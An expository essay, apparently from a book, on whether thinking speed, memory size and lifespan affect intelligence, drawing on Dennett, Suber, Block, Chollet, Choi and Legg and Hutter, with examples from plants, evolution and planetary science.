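Dennett begins with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Someone had objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because in two dimensions even five points can't all be wired to one another without wires crossing. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as richly connected as any other, but it would be slower, and a brain that is too slow can't keep its owner out of danger.

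Dennett compares two machines that run the same program, one of which is made of beer cans tied together with string and runs about a million times slower than the other. In one sense they have the same abilities, because they compute the same function. But only the fast one could guide a body through the real world, and Dennett says that for this reason alone we might call the fast machine "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

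He doesn't think a mind appears at some critical speed. If the events that mattered to a creature unfolded a hundred times more slowly, its mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. In our universe, though, that slowed creature would be "worse than moronic". Similarly, a computer that takes two days to calculate tomorrow's weather is useless to a farmer, even if every step is correct, but it would work well on a planet where the weather took a month to change.

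An odd consequence is that a mind could gain or lose intelligence by moving to a different universe, even though nothing inside the slow creature changes when it moves to ours. This makes sense if "intelligent" works like "warm enough", since the same coat can be warm enough in Lisbon but not in Siberia. But people also want to know about the mind itself, and in the terms used here, the creature's quality of thought is the same in both universes.

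A medical example that Dennett mentions in passing shows why the difference matters. He asks whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease have dementia or have normal but terribly slow brains, and remarks that the condition is just as crippling either way. That may be true for crossing a road, but if the doctor waits, a patient who is only slow will give the right answer, while a patient with dementia may never give it.

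### Suber's pails and pennies

The philosopher Peter Suber (1989) thought Dennett had described only half of the problem. In *Mind and Baud Rate*, he uses "baud rate" for the speed at which the parts of a system exchange information. Dennett is concerned with the *external* rate, which is how fast a creature must think to survive among the events around it. The *internal* rate is how fast the parts must exchange information for there to be a mind at all. Suber separates the two because a creature can't act successfully in its environment unless something like intelligence is already going on inside it.

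Suber asks whether a mind must run at some minimum internal rate. The thought experiment replaces each pulse between neurons with a person carrying a penny from one pail to another. The pails might be light years apart, and the carriers might walk.

Suber considers two ways such slowness might matter. It might be like cooling the air in a balloon, which slows the molecules and shrinks the balloon. Or it might be like running software on a slow computer, which can do the same work as a fast one. If a knob could slow a brain down, its mind might stall like an engine, fade like a light bulb, or carry on. Suber leans towards the last option, provided a mind can't notice the gaps between the exchanges that make it up. In a note from 2000 he writes that such a mind "could be just as sharp, only slower".

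That condition concerns consciousness, which is harder to settle than intelligence. The slow copy gives the same answers as the human, but this doesn't show whether it feels anything while working them out.

Suber warns against trusting intuition about very slow minds. If you read a novel at one word per year, you would lose track of the plot, but this shows only that your brain is used to a faster supply of words. He suspects that much of the appeal of Searle's Chinese room comes from its slowness, since it is hard to believe that anything as slow as a man with a rulebook could understand Chinese.

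If a mind has no minimum internal rate, then the pails and pennies could be a mind, and so perhaps could an anthill, a swamp or the circulation of money. Suber accepts that this makes most of the natural world eligible, but he says intelligence also requires a very particular pattern of exchange, and that very few of the possible patterns qualify. If you filled computer files with random bits, you could make a huge number of them without getting one that ran, let alone one that was intelligent. So a swamp's slowness doesn't rule out a mind, but the exchange of information among its parts is very weak evidence for one.

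A mind made of such pails might be possible in principle, but the universe isn't old enough for it to have done much thinking. Someone walking at 5 kilometres per hour would need about 216 million years to carry one penny a light year, so only about 64 exchanges could have taken place one after another in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang.

### What the slow copy could do

Suppose a rock rolls down a hill towards the slow copy and arrives in ten seconds. The copy has ten microseconds of subjective time, thousands of times less than it needs to notice anything. Dennett would say it isn't intelligent in practice. But a human with ten microseconds to dodge a rock would fail too, and people don't think less of someone's mind because they couldn't dodge a bullet. The copy fails because its timescale doesn't match the rock's. In a fair comparison, both minds would get the same warning in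 subjective time, and the copy would do exactly as well as the human.

The case would be different if a rock fell down the same slope once a year and the copy kept standing there. A year is about 32 seconds to the copy, so it would soon learn that the slope was dangerous. If its legs were slowed as much as its thoughts, it could walk away at about 44 metres per year. People can't dodge lightning, but they fit lightning conductors to buildings. A mind that is too slow to react to a single event can often still plan for events of that kind, and a slow mind that never did so would have a real weakness.

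Many of the copy's goals would be unaffected by its speed. If a human could prove a theorem in ten hours, the copy could prove it in about 1,140 years. It could play chess by post, taking 9.5 years over a move that a human would consider for five minutes, though it would need a succession of opponents. It could also do things that no human can do alone, such as watch an ocean grow. The Atlantic widens by a few centimetres per year, which is roughly 3 metres per hour of the copy's subjective time.

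The slow copy couldn't hold a conversation with a human, grow wheat or put out a fire. It might not survive, because rain, rot and animals would damage its body before it noticed them. People face a milder version of this problem, and reflexes handle some of it. For example, a person's hand pulls back from a hot stove before they feel the pain. With enough fast machinery to protect and repair it, the slow copy could spend its time on slow matters, just as a person doesn't have to think about digesting lunch.

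### Telling a slow agent from a long process

The slow copy is assumed to be a mind, but real candidates are harder to judge because nearly everything changes over a long enough time. Scharf (2018) speculates in *Maximum Alienness* that a lump of rock, altered by cosmic rays over a billion years, might be alive on a timescale too long for us to notice, and that the tarry chemistry of fossil fuels might be a brief glimpse of a living system that works over hundreds of millions of years. These ideas are hard to refute, but we would also expect an ordinary rock to change slowly.

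Three things would help to distinguish an agent from a long process. The first is a goal. James gave a good test for this elsewhere in the *Principles*, comparing Romeo with iron filings. Both move towards what attracts them, but if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card, while Romeo finds a way over the wall. The second is feedback, meaning that the results of the system's actions affect what it does next. The third is unity, meaning that the system's parts work towards the same goals and information from one part can guide the others. A thermostat has feedback and a goal of a sort, so passing these tests shows very little about how intelligent something is.

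### Plants

Plants are the most believable slow agents. Scharf points out that they look painfully slow to us, but seem to be feeling and exploring their surroundings in a time-lapse film. Such films can mislead, because clouds also look purposeful when sped up.

Experiments are better evidence. Charles Darwin and his son Francis reported in 1880 that grass seedlings bend towards light from one side, but not if a small opaque cap covers the tip. The bending happens lower down, so the tip must detect the light and pass on a signal. When the light moves, the shoot changes direction, and this feedback serves something like a goal.

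Whether plants learn is less clear. *Mimosa* plants fold their leaves when disturbed. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants about 15 centimetres. The plants stopped folding their leaves when dropped but still folded them when shaken, and the difference lasted a month. This looks like habituation, the simplest form of learning. Gagliano's group later reported that pea seedlings could learn to associate the breeze from a fan with light, but Kasey Markel repeated that experiment in 2020 with more plants and a blinded analysis, and found no such learning.

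A plant is arguably one agent because hormones coordinate its growth, although its branches also compete for light. A forest is much less clearly one agent. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, note that fungi live in the roots of 80% of land plant species, connect neighbouring plants, and appear able to direct nutrients to parts of a forest under stress. But sending nutrients where they are needed does not make the trees one agent, just as a parcel service does not make its customers one agent, and the trees still compete for light and space.

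Plants also aren't slow at everything. A Venus flytrap closes in about a tenth of a second, usually after an insect touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds. Most plant movement is slow because it happens by growth, so a plant's slowness comes partly from its body. Nobody knows how many "steps of thought" a bean shoot takes in an hour, or whether the phrase applies to it. Speeding up a film of the shoot makes its behaviour easier to see but no more complex.

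### Natural selection

Natural selection could be described as a very slow problem-solver because it has produced eyes, wings and the human brain. Organisms vary and pass on their traits, so traits that help them reproduce become more common, and later variations add to them.

Selection is far more efficient than trying every possibility. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins describes a program that starts with 28 random characters, copies them with occasional errors, keeps whichever copy is closest to a line from *Hamlet*, and repeats. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ (27²⁸) possible strings, but the program reached the line after 43 rounds because it kept partial successes. Selection also keeps partial successes, because each generation inherits from the organisms that reproduced in the last one.

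Dawkins stresses that he chose the program's target, the line from *Hamlet*, in advance, whereas nothing in nature stores a description of an eye and compares animals with it. Selection also can't favour a harmful change because it would lead to an improvement later. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, a detour of several metres. An engineer would reroute it, but the detour hardly mattered in the giraffe's short-necked ancestors, and the nerve lengthened gradually as their necks did.

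The hardest part of treating natural selection as a slow mind is identifying a single agent. Selection makes both cheetahs and gazelles faster, so one agent behind both would be working against itself. Selection also has no single speed. If each generation counts as a step, bacteria that divide six or seven times a day take about 60,000 steps in the 25 years that elephants need for one. It seems better to describe natural selection as a process that produces solutions to problems without being an agent that has those problems.

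### The biosphere

The astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the astrobiologist Sara Walker make the most ambitious proposal. They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge, on a planetary scale, in a way that becomes part of how the planet's systems function. They list five properties an intelligent planet should have. It should behave in ways its parts don't individually. Information should flow through its networks. Some of this information should have meaning for the system, as a trail of sugar does for a bacterium that follows it. The planet should adapt through the interactions of its parts and maintain the conditions for its own existence.

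Their clearest example is oxygen. A lifeless planet might have oxygen in its air, and the amount might rise and fall, but nothing there would treat the change as a signal. On Earth, living things respond to changes in oxygen in ways that alter the air. Researchers have proposed, for example, that methane-producing microbes help keep oxygen from exceeding 30% of the atmosphere. Other proposed feedbacks work over decades to millions of years. Frank and colleagues suggest that bacteria, which sense their surroundings and communicate by chemicals, might collectively "know" something about the planet, though they describe some of their examples as highly speculative. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, reports that the three call their paper a "thought experiment".

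There is plenty of feedback here, but not all of it is stabilising. According to the same paper, methane-producing microbes are thought to have triggered the first global glaciation, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of keeping the planet habitable. Even a long record of stability would be hard to interpret, because we know of only one inhabited planet and would not be here to observe it if its life had died out. A planet that stayed habitable by luck might therefore look much like one that regulated itself.

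Others object to treating Earth as a single living thing. Atmos' *Gaia Complex* argues that an organism belongs to a species with a shared genome, whereas Earth has no single genome and doesn't compete or reproduce with other planets. Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, try to answer this objection by arguing that Earth is an organism but not a member of an evolving population. This distinction is reasonable when applied to intelligence, since a robot that was never copied could still have goals. But the robot's goals would come from an engineer, and animals' goals come from natural selection. If neither process shaped the biosphere, we need another explanation of how it could have goals. Frank and colleagues cite recent work on how evolution might favour stabilising feedbacks on a global scale, but they acknowledge that it is still unclear how well such feedbacks work.

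They don't require a central authority, and even say that a planet run by a benevolent dictator would arguably not be intelligent as a planet, because the control would be local. Lacking a centre isn't a serious problem in itself, since no single neuron runs a brain. But a biosphere differs from a brain in that its species often live by eating one another, while a brain's neurons live or die together.

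People might give the planet goals that it lacks now. Frank and colleagues cite the international effort to save the ozone layer from industrial chemicals as an early example. That effort had goals and feedback, but they admit that individuals and governments made the decisions. They judge that today's industrial Earth shows less planetary intelligence than the earlier biosphere did, because it undermines the conditions it depends on. Their reasoning is partly about speed. They divide the time a civilisation's population takes to grow by the time the climate takes to respond. When the ratio exceeds 1, the civilisation can, within a few generations, push the climate out of the range it can tolerate. Some of the planet's own regulating processes need millions of years, so they are too slow to respond to industry in time, just as the slow copy is too slow to avoid the rolling rock.

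Lineweaver (2022), in *Planetary Intelligence*, doubts that anyone can compare biospheres by intelligence. He asks whether an atmosphere with oxygen is smarter than one without, and whether a jungle is smarter than a savannah. He concludes that the proposal is a "useful fiction" that might encourage people to look after the planet. That description seems fair for the proposal's account of the future. The claim about microbes could become more than a fiction if somebody found that the biosphere had responded to a repeated disturbance in a new and more effective way the second time.

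### Why large minds would be slow

No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the length of Earth's diameter. If every step of thought needed a signal from one side to the other, a mind as wide as Earth could take at most about 24 steps per second. Suber lists a limit on size among the requirements for a mind that must run at a certain internal rate, and notes that chip designers already have to keep the paths between components short.

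Signal delay wouldn't make an Earth-sized mind much slower than a human one if it used light or radio. Human nerve fibres carry signals at about 1 to 100 metres per second, so a signal takes between 1.5 and 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light or radio would cross the Earth-sized mind in a time within that range. The biosphere is slow because air and water carry its signals. Air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the deep ocean takes around a thousand years to circulate.

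Distance alone would make much larger minds slow. To be a million times slower than an Earth-sized mind for this reason, a mind would have to be about 12.7 billion kilometres across, which is wider than Neptune's orbit. A signal travelling at the speed of light would take roughly 100,000 years to cross a mind as wide as the Milky Way.

Parts of such a mind could still think quickly among themselves, but it might then no longer be one mind. Suber recalls a casual remark by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that minds are separate because neurons in one brain exchange information quickly, while neurons in different brains exchange it slowly, through speech and behaviour. If that is even roughly right, a galaxy-wide mind would have to think slowly to remain one mind rather than become many faster ones.

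### Why cold minds would be slow

Temperature can also limit speed. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether life could continue forever in a universe that kept getting colder. Heat jostles the parts of any system at random, so a reliable signal needs enough energy to stand out from the jostling, and a colder body can use weaker signals. Dyson assumed that any living creature could have a colder copy, with all its internal energies reduced in proportion to its temperature. Everything in the copy would then happen more slowly by the same factor, according to quantum mechanics.

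For a creature at a constant temperature, measured in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), this gives:

subjective time = clock time × temperature ÷ 300

A human body, at roughly 300 kelvins, gets one second of subjective time per second. A mind at 3 kelvins would think a hundred times more slowly and use a ten-thousandth of the power, so each thought would take a hundredth of the energy. Dyson therefore hoped that a limited store of energy might last through an unlimited number of thoughts.

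To reach the slow copy's speed in this way, a mind would have to run at 0.0003 kelvins. Empty space is now at about 2.7 kelvins because of radiation left over from the Big Bang, so such a mind would need constant refrigeration or have to wait until the universe was much colder.

Dyson's rule depends on his assumption about scaled copies, so it doesn't apply to every cold machine. Superconducting circuits at about 4 kelvins already switch billions of times per second. A mind built from them could be fast, but it would use more energy per thought than Dyson's version, and the energy would have to last. In the distant future Dyson had in mind, the stars have burned out and few events need a quick response, so Dennett's argument implies that a mind would lose little by slowing down to save energy.

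## Whether more memory or a longer life adds intelligence or only knowledge

### Locke on Pascal and the angels

People often take an excellent memory as a sign of an excellent mind. In *Of Retention*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, the philosopher John Locke repeats a report that, until his health failed, the mathematician Blaise Pascal forgot nothing he had done, read or thought since the age of reason. Locke thought this could help us imagine the greater memories of higher spirits. He supposed that some angels might keep all their past knowledge in view at once, as if in a single picture, and that this might be one way their knowledge exceeds ours.

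Pascal still fell short of the angels because he had his ideas "only by succession, not all at once". In the terms used here, he had an extraordinary long-term memory but an ordinary working memory, while the angels are extraordinary in both.

Locke thought that the speed of recall mattered as well as the number of stored ideas. He listed two defects of memory, losing ideas and being slow to find them, and he called an extreme case of the second "stupidity". He argued that someone who recalls an idea too late to use it is hardly better off than someone who never had it.

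### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with a vast memory but, he argued, no intelligence. He designed it to pass an hour-long version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker always makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine types the fourth sentence of a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and so on. If the programmers wrote the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would converse as sensibly as she does.

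Block says that the machine nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun earlier. He writes that the whole point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until somebody notices that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

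Block himself points out that his argument is limited, because by "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than somebody else. His machine is evidence that a device that only looks up stored replies doesn't think, however many replies it stores. This leaves open whether memory adds anything to a mind that already thinks.

A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals this. One difference from people is that the machine has nothing to say once its stored conversations run out. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, accepts that people may differ here, because although they eventually die or give up, they could perhaps continue for ever with unlimited memory and motivation. He answers that describing this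 difference requires separating the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, which means examining inner workings. That separation also suggests that a long life would give the mechanisms of thought more opportunity to work without making them any better.

### The size of the table

A table with an entry for every possible message would need enormous storage, even if the messages were short. If a keyboard has 30 symbols, there are 30¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴⁸. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each entry could be stored in a single atom, a solid block of 10¹⁴⁸ atoms would be more than 10²³ light years across, assuming gravity didn't crush it. A reply from the far side would take much longer than the age of the universe to arrive.

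Block supposes that two speakers exchange 100 sentences in an hour, each drawn from 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Each further sentence multiplies the total by 10¹⁵.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes lookup tables as a way to minimize computing, given enough memory. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a table of replies for conversations of up to 10²⁰ bits. Because the table is finite, some program can in principle pass any Turing test of limited length. But the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

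Some philosophers dismiss the example because of this growth. They argue that the table couldn't exist, and that a program small enough to exist would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how it produced the same behaviour with so little storage. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it would mean that a difference in size could make one program intelligent and another, with exactly the same behaviour, not intelligent.

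Block had already considered the objection about size. He is arguing about the concept of intelligence, so his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence just meant the ability to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine that replied sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. To show how little the physics matters, he imagines infinitely divisible matter, in which creatures the size of electrons could record all the conversations in a space the size of a human head.

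Dennett suggested adding to the definition that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. Block answered that this condition is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, a trimmed version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human methods may also become unmanageable on long enough tasks. He added that adopting any condition on how a system produces its replies means accepting his main claim, that the system's inner workings matter.

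Both sides can be right. The table wouldn't think even if it could exist, but our universe has no room for it, so nobody will ever talk to one. A real system that answers a huge range of new questions from a modest store of answers is therefore probably working many of them out. So when two systems perform equally well, the one with fewer stored answers gives better evidence of intelligence.

### Two measures that discount stored answers

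Chollet's definition, the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, builds this idea into a formula. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks and the different ways training might go, and gives more weight to tasks that people value. *Priors* are the relevant information that the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. *Generalization difficulty*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that the system couldn't get from its starting state together with the simplest program that handles the training examples.

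Block's machine would score zero, because it starts with every answer and so has nothing left to generalize. Like Block, Chollet says that if an engineer has written a chatbot's answer to every possible query, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

He also warns that developers can "buy" skill with experience. A program could store a huge number of video game situations, each paired with a good action, and respond to a new situation by using the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it would play well without understanding anything beyond them. He gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players in 2019, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.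 Its training was almost half as long as the life of the long-lived copy from the first section, yet even that much experience can evidently produce great skill that doesn't extend far beyond what the learner practised.

A good memory still raises a learner's score on Chollet's measure. If one learner absorbs a lesson in ten rounds and another needs a hundred, the denominator includes ten rounds of experience for the first and a hundred for the second. A learner who forgets the lesson needs the same information again, and that counts as more experience. So the large-memory copy would score higher because it needs less experience to learn, not because it has more facts.

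Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a simpler measure called *intelligence density*:

I(S) = log N(S) ÷ C(S)

Here S is the system, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce, meaning outputs that don't help predict one another. C(S) is the length of a complete description of the system, including everything it has stored. If that length is in bits, the logarithm is to base 2, so it is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N(S).

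Choi's main example is multiplication. A table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or about 700 bits in all. Long multiplication, as children learn it, uses this table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying. Choi counts one output for each pair of numbers.

| System | Description (bits) | log₂ of outputs | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for single digits | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
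| Table for numbers of up to two digits | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Method, numbers of up to two digits | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Method, numbers of up to 100 digits | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |

(Choi gives 0.00005 for the second row, but 13.3 ÷ 70,000 is about 0.0002.)

The larger table has a hundred times as many entries as the smaller one but only about a fiftieth of the density. The method's density keeps rising as the numbers get longer, because the same 800 bits work for numbers of any length. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its description stays fixed while the number of independent outputs grows without limit, and that otherwise it only memorizes or computes. A version of Block's machine that stores a reply to every 100-word conversation drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

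Density identifies lookup tables well but would be a poor way to rank minds. A single logic gate, which turns two bits into one, has a density of 0.25, about fifteen times that of two-digit long multiplication. Choi accepts that a brain has a low density on any one subject because it covers so many subjects, and relies on the growth of density instead of its value.

Memorizing answers that a system could already work out also lowers its score. If a child can work out 3 × 4 by repeated addition, memorizing the times table lengthens her description without giving her any new answers, so her density falls. She does answer much faster, which Choi describes as trading density for speed, but few teachers would say that she had become less intelligent. Working memory doesn't count, because Choi leaves the space a system uses for rough work out of its description. The large-memory copy's ability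 to hold 1,000 items at once would therefore make no direct difference to its score.

### What a small memory cannot do

Leaving out working memory is a serious mistake, because some problems can't be solved with a small memory, however much time is available. A simple example is checking that every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket after it, as in (()). *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) defines the depth at any point as the number of brackets still open, so (()) reaches a depth of 2.

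A checker that reads a string once, from left to right, can add 1 for each opening bracket, subtract 1 for each closing bracket, and stop as soon as it finds an error. If it has to handle every string up to depth *d*, the count runs from 0 to *d*, so the checker needs *d* + 1 different memory states.

The checker can't work with fewer states. Suppose a checker for depth 3 has only three. It could read zero, one, two or three opening brackets, and at least two of these four cases must leave it in the same state. If those are one bracket and three, a single closing bracket completes the first string but leaves the second with two brackets open. The checker gives both strings the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. More computing time between brackets doesn't help, because the checker no longer has the information it needs. If it can go back and reread, it can sometimes work with fewer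 states, but for any fixed number of states, some strings are still nested too deeply for it.

With several kinds of bracket, the checker has to store which kinds are open and in what order. For two kinds nested up to 10 deep, it needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 states, compared with 11 for a single kind. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) uses such strings to model human language, in which clauses can nest but memory limits how deeply. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most people have to work out on paper that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped.

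The *space hierarchy theorem*, which Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved in 1965, generalizes this. It shows that computers with sufficiently more memory can solve problems that no program can solve with less, even in unlimited time. For example, some problems need memory that grows like *n*², where *n* is the length of the input, so memory that grows only like *n* is not enough. The theorem has a similar proof to the time hierarchy theorem and the same limitation, so it doesn't cover the large-memory copy's fixed 250-fold advantage. The bracket argument does apply to memories of fixed size.

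A small memory also limits how much a system can do with more time. A machine with 30 bits of memory has 2³⁰ possible states, or about a billion. If it follows fixed rules and receives no outside input, it must return to an earlier state within about a billion steps and then repeat itself forever. At a billion steps per second, this happens within about a second.

Block's machine and the bracket checker depend on different kinds of memory. Block's machine has an immense long-term store that never changes, and needs only a little working memory to keep its place in the conversation. The bracket checker has to revise what it holds after every symbol. The theorem is also about memory that a system can rewrite as it works. Adding fixed memory may supply only more answers, whereas adding rewritable memory can let a mind solve problems it couldn't solve before.

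There is more reason to count working memory as part of intelligence than to count speed. A slow mind reaches the same answer as a fast one if it has enough time, but a checker with too few states never does. By the definitions used here, a larger working memory still doesn't count as a higher quality of thought, because quality means what a mind can work out with a given memory. Experiments are needed to determine whether people with larger working memories actually reason better.

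People can also extend their memory with outside aids. Chollet gives multiplying two ten-digit numbers as a task that needs more working memory than humans have. The usual method involves 100 single-digit products, yet a patient child can do it on paper, as Deutsch's pencil-and-paper argument predicts. Aaronson asks why paper should be allowed in measuring human ability when a computer isn't, and what the "unaided" human intellect can do. He mentions work by Drucker that uses a collection of stock photographs to extend a person's memory during mental arithmetic. Such aids blur the boundary between aided and unaided ability, but they don't let a person view everything at once like one of Locke's angels, since the child still looks at only a few of the 100 products on the paper at a time.

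### What 100,000 years would add

The long-lived copy has ordinary speed and memory, so any advantage must come from what it learns. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from *crystallized intelligence*, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Someone trying a new kind of puzzle relies mainly on fluid intelligence, while a doctor who recognizes measles at a glance relies mainly on crystallized intelligence. Chollet distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it, and relates this distinction to Cattell's.

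If the long-lived copy doesn't age, its fluid intelligence stays the same as the human's while its crystallized intelligence keeps growing. A longer life can still add more than knowledge, because some knowledge changes how a mind thinks. For example, someone who learns to solve the earlier switch puzzle by elimination can use the method on puzzles she has never seen, so learning it raises her quality of thought.

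Chollet makes a similar distinction. He treats strategies for learning as part of intelligence, and knowledge about the world as something a fair test must control for. He admits in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge also helps people learn. A copy that spent a thousand years improving its methods of reasoning could reasonably be called more intelligent than before, but not if it had spent them memorizing train timetables.

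#### The limit set by forgetting

Forgetting makes a long life less valuable than it sounds. Locke thought that all our ideas decay unless we renew them, and that the ideas of our youth "often die before us". If that is right, the copy will have to spend more and more of its time reviewing what it has already learned.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that a person studies for 2,000 hours a year, that a subject takes 1,000 hours to learn, and that keeping it up takes 20 hours a year. Someone who knows 100 subjects then spends all 2,000 hours on revision and can't add another. Starting from nothing, the number of subjects known after *t* years is

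100 × (1 − e^(−*t*/50))

where e is about 2.718. This gives 70 subjects after 60 years and more than 99 after 300. The remaining 99,700 years of the copy's life add less than one subject. It could drop old subjects and take up new ones, but it could never know many more at once than a studious human does.

The result depends on how many hours revision takes. Locke also observed that people hardly ever lose the ideas they repeat constantly, so revision might take fewer hours with practice, which would raise the limit. There would still be a limit if the hours never fell to zero. The large-memory copy needs no revision, and on the same figures it would know 120 subjects after 60 years, more than the long-lived copy would ever know at once.

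Block suggests that if people could remember only 200 years of conversation, a version of his machine might converse with them indefinitely by repeating a 1,000-year loop. A being with a much larger memory would find the loop intolerably repetitive, but Block says it would find human conversation just as repetitive. The long-lived copy might likewise forget a discovery and make it again every few thousand years.

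The ability to keep going does not show intelligence by itself either. Block points out that no human could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. The long-lived copy might pass, but nobody thinks a person is unintelligent for dying before the test ends.

### Projects longer than one life

A long life has its clearest advantage on projects that one person can't finish in an ordinary lifetime. On the figures above, a human with 60 years to study couldn't learn enough for a project that required one person to know 90 subjects, but the long-lived copy would be ready after about 115 years. Neither could learn enough for a project that required 110.

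Groups of people often manage long projects anyway. In 1705 Edmond Halley noticed that comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths. He concluded that they were one comet that returned about every 76 years, and predicted that it would return in 1758. Halley was born after the first two appearances and died in 1742, but the comet came back on time. He had used other people's records of the earlier appearances, and his own writing allowed others to check the prediction after his death.

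When researchers hand work on, each successor must first learn the field. If that takes 25 years and each researcher then works for 40, a thousand years of research takes 25 people, who together spend 625 years studying. The long-lived copy would study for only 25 years, plus any time it needed for revision. The humans' project needn't take longer by the calendar, since each researcher can study while a predecessor is still working. Handing work on fails only if learning the field takes longer than a working life and nobody can divide the field into parts.

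Chollet similarly concedes that humanity as a whole, by combining the efforts of many people over time or using external aids, can solve problems that no individual could, but he regards this as an incremental gain that still falls short of universality.

So writing and culture already give short-lived minds much of what a long life would. Any human who read the long-lived copy's notes could learn most of what it discovered, which suggests that much of its lead would be knowledge. The notes would help less with skills that are hard to put into words, and with connections that someone notices only by knowing two things at once.

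In a library of ten million books, someone who reads a book a day for 80 years gets through about 29,000. A long-lived copy of this reader could finish the library in about 27,000 years, though by then it would have forgotten most of what it read first. About 340 people could cover the same library in 80 years, but a discovery that depended on combining two of the books might have to wait until the people who had read them talked to each other.

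## How formal measures of intelligence treat time and memory

### Legg and Hutter's formula

A definition of intelligence in words can leave open whether speed counts, but a formula can't. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. An environment μ is anything the agent can interact with, such as a game or a maze. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit of program length halves the environment's weight in the score.

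In Legg and Hutter's alternation game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each turn and earns 2^(−*k*) in turn *k* if its last two choices differed. The first possible reward comes in turn 3, so the agent can earn at most 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4. In their slide game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then slide down in the next turn for 16 times what resting would have earned in that turn. Resting forever earns 1/32 in total, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/6.

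Suppose these were the only two environments and their shortest programs were 3 and 5 bits long. (Real programs would be longer.) Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Alternation game | Slide game | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates, and climbs | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.0365 |
| Alternates, but always rests | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.0322 |
| Never alternates, but climbs | 0 | 1/6 | 0.0052 |

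An agent that is good only at the alternation game scores about six times as high as one that is good only at the slide game, mostly because the alternation game is simpler.

The real measure covers infinitely many environments, so an agent has to be good at many things to score well. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score below a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Nobody can calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language.

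### Turns instead of seconds

The agent and the environment take turns, with no limit on how long the agent can take. The formula represents an agent only as a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions. If a choice takes the human ten seconds, it takes the fast copy a hundredth of a second and the slow copy 116 days. But all three make the same choices, so they get the same score.

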